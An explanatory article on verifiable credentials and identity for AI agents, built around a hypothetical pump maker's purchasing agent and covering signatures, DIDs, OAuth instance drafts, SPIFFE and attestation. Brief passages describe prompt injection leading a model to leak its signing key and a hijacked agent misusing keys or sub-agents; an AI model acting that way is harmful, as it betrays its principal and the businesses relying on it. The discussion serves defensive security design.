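# Verifiable credentials for AI agents: identity, delegated authority and trust in issuers

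## What is a verifiable credential?

A verifiable credential is a set of claims about a subject, digitally signed by its issuer so that others can detect any change. The subject can be a person, a company or a piece of software. The current standard is *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, adopted in May 2025. Its examples are mostly familiar documents such as driving licences and university degrees. Developers now use the same format for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as calling online services, with limited supervision. An agent that orders goods or moves money will often deal with businesses that know nothing about it, and those businesses can check its credential.

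In a hypothetical case, a pump maker uses an AI agent to buy parts. The pump maker is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. On Monday morning, the company's purchasing manager authorises the agent to spend up to €5,000 in total before Friday. The agent orders €3,800 worth of shaft seals, to be paid for after delivery, from a supplier the company has never dealt with. The supplier has only a message that anyone could have sent, so it doesn't know whom the agent acts for or what it is authorised to spend.

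Before it ships, the supplier needs to know that the pump maker exists and that it really appointed this agent. It also needs some assurance that it is dealing with that agent, and not with a program replaying the agent's old messages. It needs to know whether the agent's authority covers €3,800 today, and whether the pump maker has withdrawn that authority since Monday. Credentials can help a good deal with these questions. The supplier would also like to know whether it will be paid, but credentials can help very little with that.

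### Keys, hashes and signatures

Digital signatures depend on a pair of keys, which are large numbers that a program generates together. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret, but can give the public key to anyone who wants to check the signatures. In a sound scheme, nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so the supplier can check the pump maker's signatures without being able to forge them.

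A signing program usually first applies a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). The program then signs the hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing "5000" to "50000" in the document gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find a second document with the same hash.

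Let *c* be the credential and *H* the hash function. The pump maker computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*c*)) and attaches *s* to the credential. The supplier receives a document *c′* with *s* attached, computes *H*(*c′*), and runs Verify(public key, *H*(*c′*), *s*). Verify returns "true" only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that hash. If anyone altered the spending limit on the way, *H*(*c′*) differs from *H*(*c*) and the check fails.

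Software often rearranges a document without changing its meaning, for example by adding spaces or listing the fields in another order, and any such change would alter the hash. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu et al., 2026) therefore describes a step before hashing, called canonicalization, in which the program removes these differences. The verifier repeats both steps before checking the signature.

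All of this depends on the signature scheme staying secure. Alkhraishi and colleagues list two W3C drafts intended to protect credentials if it fails. One defines signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The other lets issuers publish lists of compact fingerprints of the credentials they have issued, as a backup in case someone later breaks the signing key.

### Issuer, holder and verifier

In the W3C standard's terms, the issuer makes and signs the claims, the holder keeps and presents the credential, and the verifier receives it and decides whether to rely on it. In the example, the pump maker is the issuer, the agent is the holder, and the supplier is the verifier. Strictly speaking, the holder may be the software that runs the agent, because that software stores the credential and the private key.

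The agent is also the subject of this credential, because the claims are about it. But the holder of a credential need not be its subject. Sporny and colleagues give the example of a parent who holds a child's credentials. The supplier can learn little from a credential issued by a pump maker it doesn't know, so suppose the agent also carries one from a national business register, containing the pump maker's legal name and registration number. The company is the subject of that second credential, and the agent only holds a copy.

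The roles can also switch during a conversation. Before revealing its spending limit, the agent might require proof that the supplier is a real business, in which case the supplier becomes the holder and the agent becomes the verifier. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which two agents from different organisations present credentials to each other before doing any business.

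Verifiable credentials differ from "log in with" buttons on websites mainly by separating the issuer from the holder. With those buttons, a single identity provider keeps the user's identity information and takes part in the login. With a credential, the pump maker signs on Monday and can then drop out of the exchange. The supplier needs the pump maker's public key and some way to learn if the credential is withdrawn, but it does not have to call the purchasing manager about each order.

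### The parts of a credential

A simplified version of the purchasing agent's credential might look like this:

```json
{
  "@context": ["W3C credential terms v2", "purchasing terms v1"],
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "PurchasingMandate"],
  "issuer": "did:example:pumpmaker",
  "validFrom": "2026-12-07T08:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-10T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:agent-31",
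    "actsFor": "did:example:pumpmaker",
    "spendingLimit": {
      "amount": 5000,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "basis": "total"
    }
  },
  "credentialStatus": "entry 412 in the pump maker's status list",
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "eddsa-rdfc-2022",
    "verificationMethod": "did:example:pumpmaker#key-1",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "(the signature, a long string of characters)"
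  }
}
```

The `@context` field points to the vocabularies that define the other field names; in a real credential, its entries are web addresses. The W3C's own vocabulary covers general terms such as `issuer` and `validFrom`, while `actsFor` and `spendingLimit` come from an invented list of purchasing terms. Sporny and colleagues require developers to understand every vocabulary their application uses, at least as far as it affects what the terms mean. If a supplier's software doesn't recognize `spendingLimit`, it can check the signature but can't determine how much the agent may spend.

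The `type` field lets the supplier's software check whether it has received the kind of document it asked for. The `issuer` field identifies the pump maker. The standard requires both fields, along with `@context` and `credentialSubject`, and the issuer must also secure the credential cryptographically. Most other fields are optional, including the dates `validFrom` and `validUntil`. A credential with neither date counts as valid indefinitely, which would be a poor default for permission to spend money. In the example, the authority expires at the end of Thursday.

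The claims are in `credentialSubject`. Its `id` identifies the agent, `actsFor` names the principal, and `spendingLimit` gives the total the agent may spend. A supplier can't check whether an order would exceed that total, because it can't see what the agent has spent elsewhere. If the agent sent orders for €3,800 to two different suppliers, each would find a genuine credential with a €5,000 limit, and the agent would have exceeded the pump maker's limit by €2,600.

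The `credentialStatus` field gives the location where the supplier can check whether the issuer has revoked the credential, meaning withdrawn it before it expires. The `proof` field contains the signature, the method that produced it, and a pointer to the public key that checks it. The signature here is an embedded proof, the standard's term for a signature inside the document. Issuers can also use an enveloping proof, which wraps the whole credential in a signed package, but the choice matters to programmers and hardly affects the supplier.

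An agent's credential can contain quite different claims from these. AGNTCY's *Verifiable Credentials*, part of the documentation for a framework that connects agents, describes an "Agent Badge" that contains a technical definition of the agent, with a separate badge for each software version. The W3C standard does not limit what an issuer may claim. It is still developing, and W3C published the *First Public Working Draft* of version 2.1 in April 2026 (Herman, 2026).

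### Decentralized identifiers

The strings that begin with `did:` in the example are decentralized identifiers, or DIDs. A DID resolves to a document listing the public keys of whoever controls it. The middle part of the string, `example`, names a method, which tells software where to find that document, and the last part identifies one DID within that method. The document can also state what each key is for. The pump maker might have a key for signing credentials, and the agent might have one for proving that it controls its own DID. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny and Longley, 2026) revises the W3C's specification for DIDs. As of March 2026, the revision was a candidate for adoption, not yet a finished standard.

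Where a DID document is kept affects how far anyone should trust it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues put their agents' DID documents on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations maintain jointly, where only the party with the private key may update its own entry. They note that the Agent Network Protocol keeps the documents on ordinary web servers, which are easier to run, but whoever controls the server can replace the keys.

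A DID's keys can change while the identifier stays the same. If the pump maker fears that someone has copied the agent's key, the agent's software can generate a new key pair and update the DID document. The credential still refers to `did:example:agent-31`, so nobody has to reissue it.

A DID document contains no name, address or company number, and anyone can create one. The supplier can therefore use `did:example:pumpmaker` to find a key, but can't tell from the identifier alone who owns that key, even though it contains the word "pumpmaker". The business register's credential links the DID to a registered company. DIDs are optional. An issuer can identify itself with an ordinary web address, and Alkhraishi and colleagues describe a draft extension in which the issuer writes the subject's public key directly into the credential. They compare checking that the presenter holds the right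 key to a police officer comparing the photograph on a driving licence with the driver's face.

### Presenting a credential

A credential is only data, and data is easy to copy. If the agent simply sent its credential to the supplier, a dishonest employee there could forward it to another company and pose as the agent. The holder therefore wraps one or more credentials in a presentation, a package made for one particular verifier, and signs the package with its own key. Some forms of presentation also allow selective disclosure, in which the holder proves some claims and keeps others back. Sporny and colleagues advise that a presentation should be extremely short-lived and tied to a challenge from the verifier. For the shaft seals, the exchange could run as follows:

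1. The supplier generates a random number that it has never used before and sends it to the agent with a request for proof of authority.
2. The agent's software puts the spending credential and the business register's credential into a presentation. It adds the random number and the supplier's domain name, then signs the package with the agent's private key.
3. The supplier looks up `did:example:agent-31`, takes the public key from the DID document and checks the signature. It confirms that the number is the one it has just sent.
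4. The supplier compares the DID that signed the presentation with the `id` in the spending credential's `credentialSubject`. They must match.
5. The supplier looks up the pump maker's DID and checks the signature on the spending credential, then does the same for the business register's credential. It also confirms that the register's credential is about the same DID that issued the spending credential.

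The random number prevents replay attacks. An eavesdropper who recorded Monday's exchange has a signature over Monday's number, which won't be accepted on Tuesday because the number will be different. The domain name prevents a dishonest supplier from passing an honest supplier's challenge to the agent and then forwarding the agent's answer as its own. The answer includes the dishonest supplier's domain, so the honest supplier will reject it.

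The comparison in step 4 is easy to overlook. Sporny and colleagues warn that a verifier cannot generally assume any connection between a presentation and the credentials inside it. Without the comparison, a thief could create a new DID, place a stolen credential in a presentation, and sign the supplier's challenge with its own key. Both signatures would be valid, but they would belong to unrelated parties. The comparison is impossible when the issuer has left out the subject's `id`. Such a bearer credential protects privacy, but anyone with a copy can use it, so few companies would want to grant spending authority with one.

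After step 4, the supplier has proof of possession, a fresh signature showing that the presenter controls the private key named in the credential (here, through the agent's DID). The signature does not show that the right agent is using the key, because a thief who copied both the credential and the key would pass the same test. The language model inside an agent does not make the signature itself. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gave their models separate software tools for signing and checking, and for simplicity they kept the private keys in ordinary files.

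### Older ways of identifying software

Businesses let one another's software into their systems every day, mostly without verifiable credentials. An API key is a secret string that a service gives to a customer, whose program sends it with each request. An OAuth token is a pass, usually short-lived, that a program gets from an authorization server, often after a user has agreed to give it access. A website certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site.

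| | Who signs | Who can check | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Nobody | The service that created it | Usually nothing but a secret, which the service matches to an account |
| OAuth access token | The authorization server, if it signs its tokens at all | Services that have an arrangement with that server | What the program may access and for how long, or a code for looking this up |
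| Website certificate | A certificate authority | Any browser or program that accepts that authority | A public key and the domain name it belongs to, sometimes with an organisation's name |
| Verifiable credential | Any issuer | Anyone who can obtain the issuer's public key | Whatever claims the issuer chooses to make |

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues point out that the Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for messages between agents, relies on website certificates and a login system built on OAuth. They argue that these tools suit a person who starts a session and gives consent, but give too little support to an agent acting on authority delegated by someone else. This argument is persuasive for the pump maker and the supplier, which are strangers, but less so for established trading partners. If the pump maker already had an account with the supplier, an API key with a €5,000 cap on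 the supplier's own system would be enough. It would be much simpler, and it would enforce the cap on every order placed there.

The technical gap is also smaller than the table may suggest. Many OAuth tokens are signed documents in a format called JSON Web Token, and the W3C standard lets issuers secure credentials with the same family of formats. The main difference is that an OAuth token is normally meant for services that have agreed in advance to accept it, whereas the pump maker can sign its credential without knowing which supplier will read it.

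Website certificates work between strangers by delegating trust widely. A browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, or from any authority that one of those has approved. Sporny and colleagues start instead from a model in which the verifier either trusts a particular issuer directly or does not, so the supplier must decide for itself whether to recognise the business register as an issuer. They also urge developers to study the security weaknesses of the certificate system before copying it.

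### What a signature shows

If every check succeeds, the supplier knows that the credential was signed with the private key belonging to `did:example:pumpmaker` and that nobody has changed its contents since. It does not know that the contents are true. As Sporny and colleagues write, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." They distinguish verification, which establishes that the credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, from validation, in which the verifier decides under its own business rules whether that statement is good enough for the purpose at hand.

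Checking the signature takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether to rely on the signed claim takes judgement. A pump maker close to bankruptcy can sign a €5,000 spending limit just as validly as a prosperous one. The business register can enter false information by mistake or because it accepted forged papers, and then sign the entry with its genuine key. The supplier's software would report a valid signature in each case.

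## What does an agent's credential identify?

The spending credential in the example grants its authority to `did:example:agent-31`. The supplier can confirm that the sender of the order holds the right key, but the pump maker could have meant "agent-31" to be a language model, a program with certain instructions and tools, one running copy of that program, or anything that holds its permission to buy. The difference hardly matters on Monday morning, because all four are present, but it starts to matter when someone copies or updates the agent.

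### Four levels of identity

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, sort the possibilities into four types. The model is what training produced: the weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the architecture that processes inputs with them. The agent, in a narrower sense than usual, is a configured deployment of a model, with a system prompt (its standing instructions), perhaps a persona, and access to certain tools. The workload is a particular running process. Delegated identity is the authority that a person or organisation has granted. For the pump maker, the types look like this:

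| Level | In the pump maker's case | Typical evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the agent | A model card, or a hash of the weights | Until the developer retrains it |
| Configured agent | The purchasing instructions and ordering tools | An agent card, or a hash of the system prompt | A session or task |
| Workload | The process running on a server on Monday | A short-lived certificate | Until the process stops |
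| Delegated authority | Permission to spend up to €5,000 | An OAuth token or another signed grant | As long as the grant |

The model is the most stable of these, but the supplier learns little from its name, because the pump maker's competitors may use the same model. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, doesn't help much either. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

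The configured agent is closer to what most people mean by "the agent", but its owner can change every part of it. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, since an attacker can insert text into the prompt or steal a credential without altering the model. They say the configured agent lasts for a session or task. That seems too short for the written instructions, which might stay the same for months. The instructions and the session are separate things, and a credential could identify either.

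Workload identity is the best-developed form of agent identity. SPIFFE checks running software before issuing it a short-lived certificate. SPIFFE and a related IETF effort form the only entry rated production-ready among the ten standards and guidelines in the Otsuka survey. The certificate shows which process is connected, but not what that process will do next or what anyone has authorised it to do.

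Unlike the rest, delegated authority needs something else to hold it, which can be a model, a configured agent or a workload. The pump maker's credential delegates authority but doesn't specify which of the three agent-31 is.

### Identifying one instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes identifying individual instances of AI systems. In the paper's definition, an instance corresponds to a user and a history of interaction, roughly one chat session. The paper compares an instance to a particular Boeing 747, which has its own tail number and maintenance history but shares its design with other 747s. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. If agent-31 started flooding the supplier with malformed orders, the supplier would want to block that agent without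 blocking every customer of the same software company.

An ID in this proposal contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which can be any information relevant to the instance. A simple identifier has two parts, one shared by all instances of the system and one unique to the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest attributes that link to the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that this one came from or created.

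The ID's main advantage over an API key is that it stays the same across services. A shop can cancel a misbehaving agent's key, but the agent can still go to another shop. With an ID, both shops could report the same instance to the company running it, which could then shut it down. This scenario is hypothetical. In another, about scam calls, Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save investigators some time. They recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services.

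A signature lets a verifier detect an altered or forged ID, but not a genuine ID that an attacker has attached to a different instance. Some schemes therefore add attestation, which is signed evidence about what software is running and where.

A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the definition of an agent instance to one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history, memory and tools, much as an operating system gives each running program its own process number. Many organisations identify agents much less precisely. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

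### Linking an agent to a person or company

AI agents are not legal entities, so a supplier can't invoice or sue an instance of one. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues therefore describe identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent, an instance or its actions. They compare it to the way number plates and registries connect cars to drivers.

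In the example, the business register's credential covers the first part, and the `actsFor` field in the spending credential covers the second. Without the spending credential, any agent could attach a copy of the register's credential and falsely claim to work for the company.

The link can also be to an action instead of an agent. The pump maker could sign the €3,800 order itself without saying anything about the software that prepared it. Chan and colleagues leave open which actions to link, but suggest that linking groups of actions may be more practical than linking single mouse clicks. Binding also doesn't require a public name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only if, for example, a court case required it.

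A credential may name any of several parties involved with an agent besides its principal. The developer trained the model. The deployer runs the agent for its users, sometimes using another deployer's service. An overseer reviews what the agent does. One company can fill more than one role. For example, a pump maker that ran the agent on its own servers would be both deployer and principal.

The supplier might need to reach different parties for different problems. It would send the invoice to the principal, but if agent-31 repeated its order four hundred times in an hour, the deployer could probably stop it fastest. The purchasing manager, as overseer, would know whether an odd order was intentional. The example credential names only the pump maker, so it gives the supplier no way to contact the deployer. Chan and colleagues note that many online services already authenticate users, but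 that no comparable system exists for other parties, such as overseers or insurers that accept responsibility for some of an agent's actions.

### When the agent changes

A credential describes its subject as it was when the issuer signed. The pump maker signs on Monday, and by Thursday the deployer may have copied the agent a thousand times. The credential describes every copy equally well if "agent-31" names a configuration, but only the original if it names an instance. Chan and colleagues (2024) treat a copy as a new instance even if it inherits the original's whole history, because the two can behave differently from then on. They would give the copy its own ID, linked to the original's.

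The supplier can't tell which meaning the pump maker had in mind. If the copies share one private key, each passes every check the original would, and a thousand suppliers could each accept an order for €5,000. The pump maker would then owe €5 million on a €5,000 mandate. Otsuka and colleagues say that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware.

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to OAuth, would give each instance of an agent its own identifier. An "agent attester", typically the platform that runs the agents, assigns the identifier and is not allowed to derive it from a key, because a routine change of keys would then appear to create a new agent. One instance can therefore use several keys over time, and several instances can share one key. The weakness is that outsiders have to trust the attester to assign identifiers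 correctly. If it gives a pool of instances the same identifier, a service that tries to block one of them will block them all, and McGuinness acknowledges that the authorization server can't check whether instances share an identifier.

A model update raises a different problem. If the deployer replaces the model on Monday night, the spending credential is still accurate on Tuesday because it contains no claim about the model, but a credential that names the old model no longer describes the agent. The two proposals disagree about whether the instance keeps its identity. Chan and colleagues say the system part of the ID should change with the model, so Tuesday's agent has a new ID. McGuinness keeps the instance identifier and treats only the model claim as out of date, so the attester must issue fresh evidence before the agent can obtain more tokens. An agent that hands an occasional operation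 to another model needs no new evidence.

An auditor would probably prefer the OAuth draft because it keeps the records of one task under one identifier. A supplier that trusted the agent because of its past behaviour would be better off with the 2024 proposal, since the ID itself shows that something has changed. Both depend on someone keeping the information up to date. If the model is swapped after a token is issued, the token can go on naming the old model until it expires, and the authorization server can't detect the change. Documentation can also fall behind. Chan and colleagues found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

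An edited prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can, and it is easier to overlook. If the purchasing manager changes the prompt from "buy only from approved suppliers" to "buy from the cheapest supplier", the model and the key stay the same. Monday's credential is still a correct record of the pump maker's grant, but if the supplier took it as a description of the configured agent, it is now wrong. The claims in the McGuinness draft cover the platform, the model and the runtime environment but not the prompt, so they would all remain true after the edit.

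An issuer could include a hash of the prompt, which Otsuka and colleagues list as typical evidence for a configured agent. But the hash changes completely whether someone corrects a spelling mistake or removes a safeguard. It also stays the same if the agent follows hidden instructions in a web page. If the pump maker wants its grant to depend on the prompt, the simplest course is to withdraw the credential and issue a new one whenever it makes an edit that matters.

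Agent-31 might also create a sub-agent that compares seal prices for ten seconds and then stops. Monday's credential doesn't describe this sub-agent, even if it uses the same model as agent-31, because it is a new instance with its own task. If the sub-agent borrows agent-31's key, the supplier will record agent-31 as the sender. Under the McGuinness draft, a sub-agent that needs its own access token must present its own evidence, and the token also lists the agent that created the sub-agent, so a hijacked agent can't hide by working through sub-agents.

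Registering programs by hand is impractical when each may run for only ten seconds. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026) propose that a service decide once to trust a platform's identity provider. The service then accepts signed identifiers for programs it has never encountered and uses its own rules to determine what each may do. The provider never reassigns an identifier, so an entry in the supplier's log would still refer to one particular sub-agent after that sub-agent had stopped. The five authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and three identity companies, but they describe the draft as exploratory and not as their employers' position. The draft covers only programs acting on their own behalf, so the supplier would learn nothing from it about the pump maker.

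### Software or instance?

OAuth's identifiers are ambiguous in a similar way. A program that uses OAuth has a client identifier, which it usually receives when its maker registers it with an authorization server. In the blog post *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients*, McGuinness calls the registered application, such as Slack, a logical client. An application usually has one logical client, which lasts for years, whereas a runtime instance is a specific running copy of the application.

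The distinction rarely matters for a calendar app, because the copies all do much the same thing. But an agent platform may run a separate instance for every user session or task under a single client identifier. The services it contacts receive only that identifier, so "every agent session collapses into one identity", as McGuinness writes. To stop one agent, a service would have to block the whole platform or find another way to tell the platform's agents apart.

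The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body responsible for OAuth, has been discussing the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one instance of it for much of 2026. Minutes of its OAuth working group from June mention an "instance identifier separate from class identifier". In September the group met online to discuss whether some of OAuth's old assumptions still hold, as Heather Flanagan, who writes about digital identity standards, reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026). At IETF 127 in November, a joint session with the working group on workload identity discussed the assumptions behind client identifiers. Flanagan describes that session in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), and comments that "we've not always been terribly precise" about the difference between software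 and an instance of it. She mentions no decision.

Current drafts suggest a possible compromise, which is to identify the software and the running instance separately. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) makes the client identifier, which names the software, a web address where an authorization server can find information about the client. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*, on which the agent profile builds, keeps the client identifier for the software and identifies the running instance in a separate field of the token. This arrangement seems better because a service can then set rules for a whole platform and still block a single instance. The working group has adopted only the Parecki and Smith draft. The instance drafts are individual proposals with no formal standing, and another IETF draft, from July 2026, treats an AI agent simply as a workload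 that needs an identifier and credentials.

### Authority without identity

Some services may not need to identify the agent. Flanagan lists several reasons to do so, including determining who is liable when something goes wrong, filtering out malicious requests and giving agents more efficient ways to use a service. Each reason calls for different information. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, just as an usher can check that a cinema ticket is valid for tonight's film without asking who bought it.

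In the example, the pump maker pays for the shaft seals after delivery, so the supplier needs to know which company will owe it €3,800. It does not need the name of the model, the text of the prompt or the number of the process that sent the order. If agent-31 paid in advance, the supplier could release the seals to whoever presented a valid collection code.

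## How is a credential tied to a running agent?

A thief who copies agent-31's private key can pass the supplier's checks while running a different program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between who holds the key and what code is running. An agent has no fingerprint to check, as a human user does, so developers have tried to tie the key to something harder to copy or steal, such as a chip, a process the platform has checked, or the agent's own code.

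### Keeping the key away from the model

The simplest precaution is to store the key where the language model can't read it. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will process (prompt injection), and a model with access to the key might then print it in a reply. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore forbids giving the model any access to the agent's credentials. The IETF's workload identity working group has since adopted the draft and continues it under a new name.

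In practice, a separate program, often called a wallet, holds the key. The model sends the wallet an order to sign and gets back only the signature. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, the token vault, for passwords and access tokens. The agent holds only a reference to the credential, and the vault either calls the outside service itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call. A stolen reference doesn't reveal the credential, and the owner can cancel the reference at any time.

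Someone who breaks into the server may still be able to copy the wallet's key file. A hardware module, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many computers, prevents this by signing inside a chip that never releases the key. Kasselman and colleagues say such hardware makes theft harder, but they don't require it.

An attacker can still misuse the key without copying it. Anyone who takes over agent-31 can send the module a false order, and the module will sign it. The wallet can limit the damage by applying its own rules. Every order passes through it, so it could keep a running total and refuse to sign any order that would take the total past €5,000. No single supplier could do this, because each sees only its own orders.

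The supplier can't see any of these precautions, because a signature looks the same whether the key is in a chip or a file. It has to trust what the pump maker says about where the key is, or ask for evidence from the hardware.

### Certificates that last an hour

Stolen keys do less harm if they soon stop working. SPIFFE, the workload identity standard, gives programs certificates that last one hour by default. A thief with a program's key can impersonate it until its certificate expires, as Vega acknowledges in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (2020).

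Replacing every key each hour requires an automatic way to decide which program gets which certificate. SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, has a helper program on each machine and a central server that signs certificates. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.) The operator first registers the conditions a program must meet to get a certificate. In Vega's example, a payments service must run on an Amazon server in a particular security group and start from a particular container image, which is a packaged copy of the program. It must also have the right namespace and service account in Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across servers.

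The pump maker could set similar conditions for agent-31. The issuing process, which SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes in detail, would then run roughly as follows:

1. The helper starts up and obtains a document from the cloud provider that identifies the machine.
2. The server confirms the document with the provider. It then gives the helper a certificate of its own and a list of the programs entitled to run on that machine.
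3. Agent-31's process asks the helper for a certificate. It doesn't need a password or any other secret to do so.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes how that process started.
5. The helper compares the answers with the registered conditions. If they match, it gives the process a private key and a certificate signed by the server.

The third step removes the old problem of where to keep the first password, which a program uses to obtain all its others. The helper also generates the private key on the same machine, so the key never crosses the network. SPIFFE offers tokens as an alternative to certificates, but anyone who intercepts a token can replay it, so SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible.

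Vega warns that an attacker who gets into the central server's database could register programs of their own. If the server relies on an outside certificate authority, a break-in at that authority compromises every identity in the system. The helper also depends on information from the operating system, which an attacker with full control of the machine could falsify.

SPIFFE is a practical choice within one company. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, uses it in production together with OAuth. SPIFFE gives less assurance to an outside company. The supplier would have to obtain the public keys of the pump maker's server, and would then learn only that agent-31 had met conditions that the pump maker chose and checked itself. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid DID and a valid SPIFFE certificate even if its model is compromised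 or its machine has been tampered with.

### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected region of a computer in which a program can run without the rest of the machine being able to read or change it. The protection holds even against the operating system and the machine's owner. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check which program is inside:

1. The platform measures the program by computing a hash, *m*, of the exact image that it loads into the enclave.
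2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, *n*. The platform signs a document containing *m*, *n* and usually the hash of a public key, *pk*, that belongs to the enclave. In short, the attestation is *σ* = Sign(attestation key, (*m*, *n*, *H*(*pk*))).
3. The verifier compares *m* with the value it expects. It also confirms that *n* is the number it sent, and that the attestation key traces back to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the same three checks.

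Including *pk* ties the key to the code. If the private key was generated inside the enclave and the program never exports it, a thief who copies the server's entire disk still can't sign as agent-31. An issuer could check the attestation once and name *pk* in the credential, so the supplier would only need to check an ordinary signature.

The same program can run in many enclaves with the same measurement, *m*. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that attestation makes an agent harder to clone but doesn't rule cloning out. A credential that names only *m* would therefore fit every copy. Naming the key *pk* limits the credential to the enclave that holds that key.

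A matching hash is also no use to a supplier that doesn't know what the program does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that attestation identifies code without showing that it is harmless. To show that, someone must audit the source code, and others must be able to rebuild the same image from it. The pump maker probably wouldn't publish its purchasing software to allow this.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by attesting only a public part of the agent, its guardrail, which is a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its guardrail in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The enclave measured the guardrail first and then loaded the developer's private agent. Each attestation also contained a hash of the user's message and the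 agent's response, so a developer couldn't attach it to a different response.

The checks caught all 210 simulated attacks. Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in 10 of them, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in the other 100. Creating an attestation took 97.8 milliseconds and checking it took 5.1. The guardrails and responses took 25–38% longer with an enclave, but response times varied so widely that these percentages are rough. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory.

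The user still has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. The attestation also does not cover the developer's prompt or the model, GPT-5.1, which ran behind an external API.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It presents Omega, a system that runs both the agents and the language model on protected processors and graphics chips. Before a model, a prompt or an adapter (a small add-on that adjusts a model) can influence an agent, Omega measures it and adds the hash to the agent's attested identity. Measuring everything for every action would be slow, so Omega measures the fixed platform once and then adds only the parts that change. Bodea and colleagues report that it runs about as fast as an unprotected system. They assume the hardware works correctly and exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks,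 which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

### Binding Agent ID

Lin and colleagues propose treating the program itself as the agent's identity, without special hardware. Their system, Binding Agent ID (BAID), uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces a proof that the program gave a certain output.

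Let *P* be the agent's program and *C* a commitment to it, which works much like a hash. For public inputs *x*, private inputs *w* and output *y*, the proof shows that

*P*(*x*, *w*) = *y* and Commit(*P*) = *C*.

If a thief replaces *P* with another program, the commitment no longer equals *C*, so the thief can't produce a valid proof, even with the agent's private key.

To register an agent, the owner first passes an identity check that can keep their name private, and a program on a blockchain creates a record for them. The owner's device then scans their face and stores a numerical template of it in the agent's configuration file. The software computes an agent ID from the program commitment, the owner's ID, a readable name and a hash of the configuration. It stores the agent ID on the blockchain under the owner's record.

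When the agent later deals with a stranger, the protocol runs as follows:

1. A camera captures the operator's face, and a neural network turns the image into a list of 128 numbers, **v**. The agent proves that **v** is close enough to the stored template **t**, meaning that (**v** · **t**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**t**‖) ≥ *τ* for some threshold *τ*. The proof reveals neither list.
2. The agent proves that the hash of its configuration file matches the one on the blockchain.
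3. In each turn of the conversation, the agent sends a prompt to a language model, receives a reply, runs any tool that the reply calls for and updates its memory. It then proves that the program handled all this correctly. Each proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can skip, repeat or reorder a turn.
4. The verifier checks the last proof, along with a verifiable credential that sets out what the owner has authorised.

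Lin and colleagues built the blockchain programs and the chain of proofs, and tested a three-turn conversation on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory:

| Step | Time to create the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
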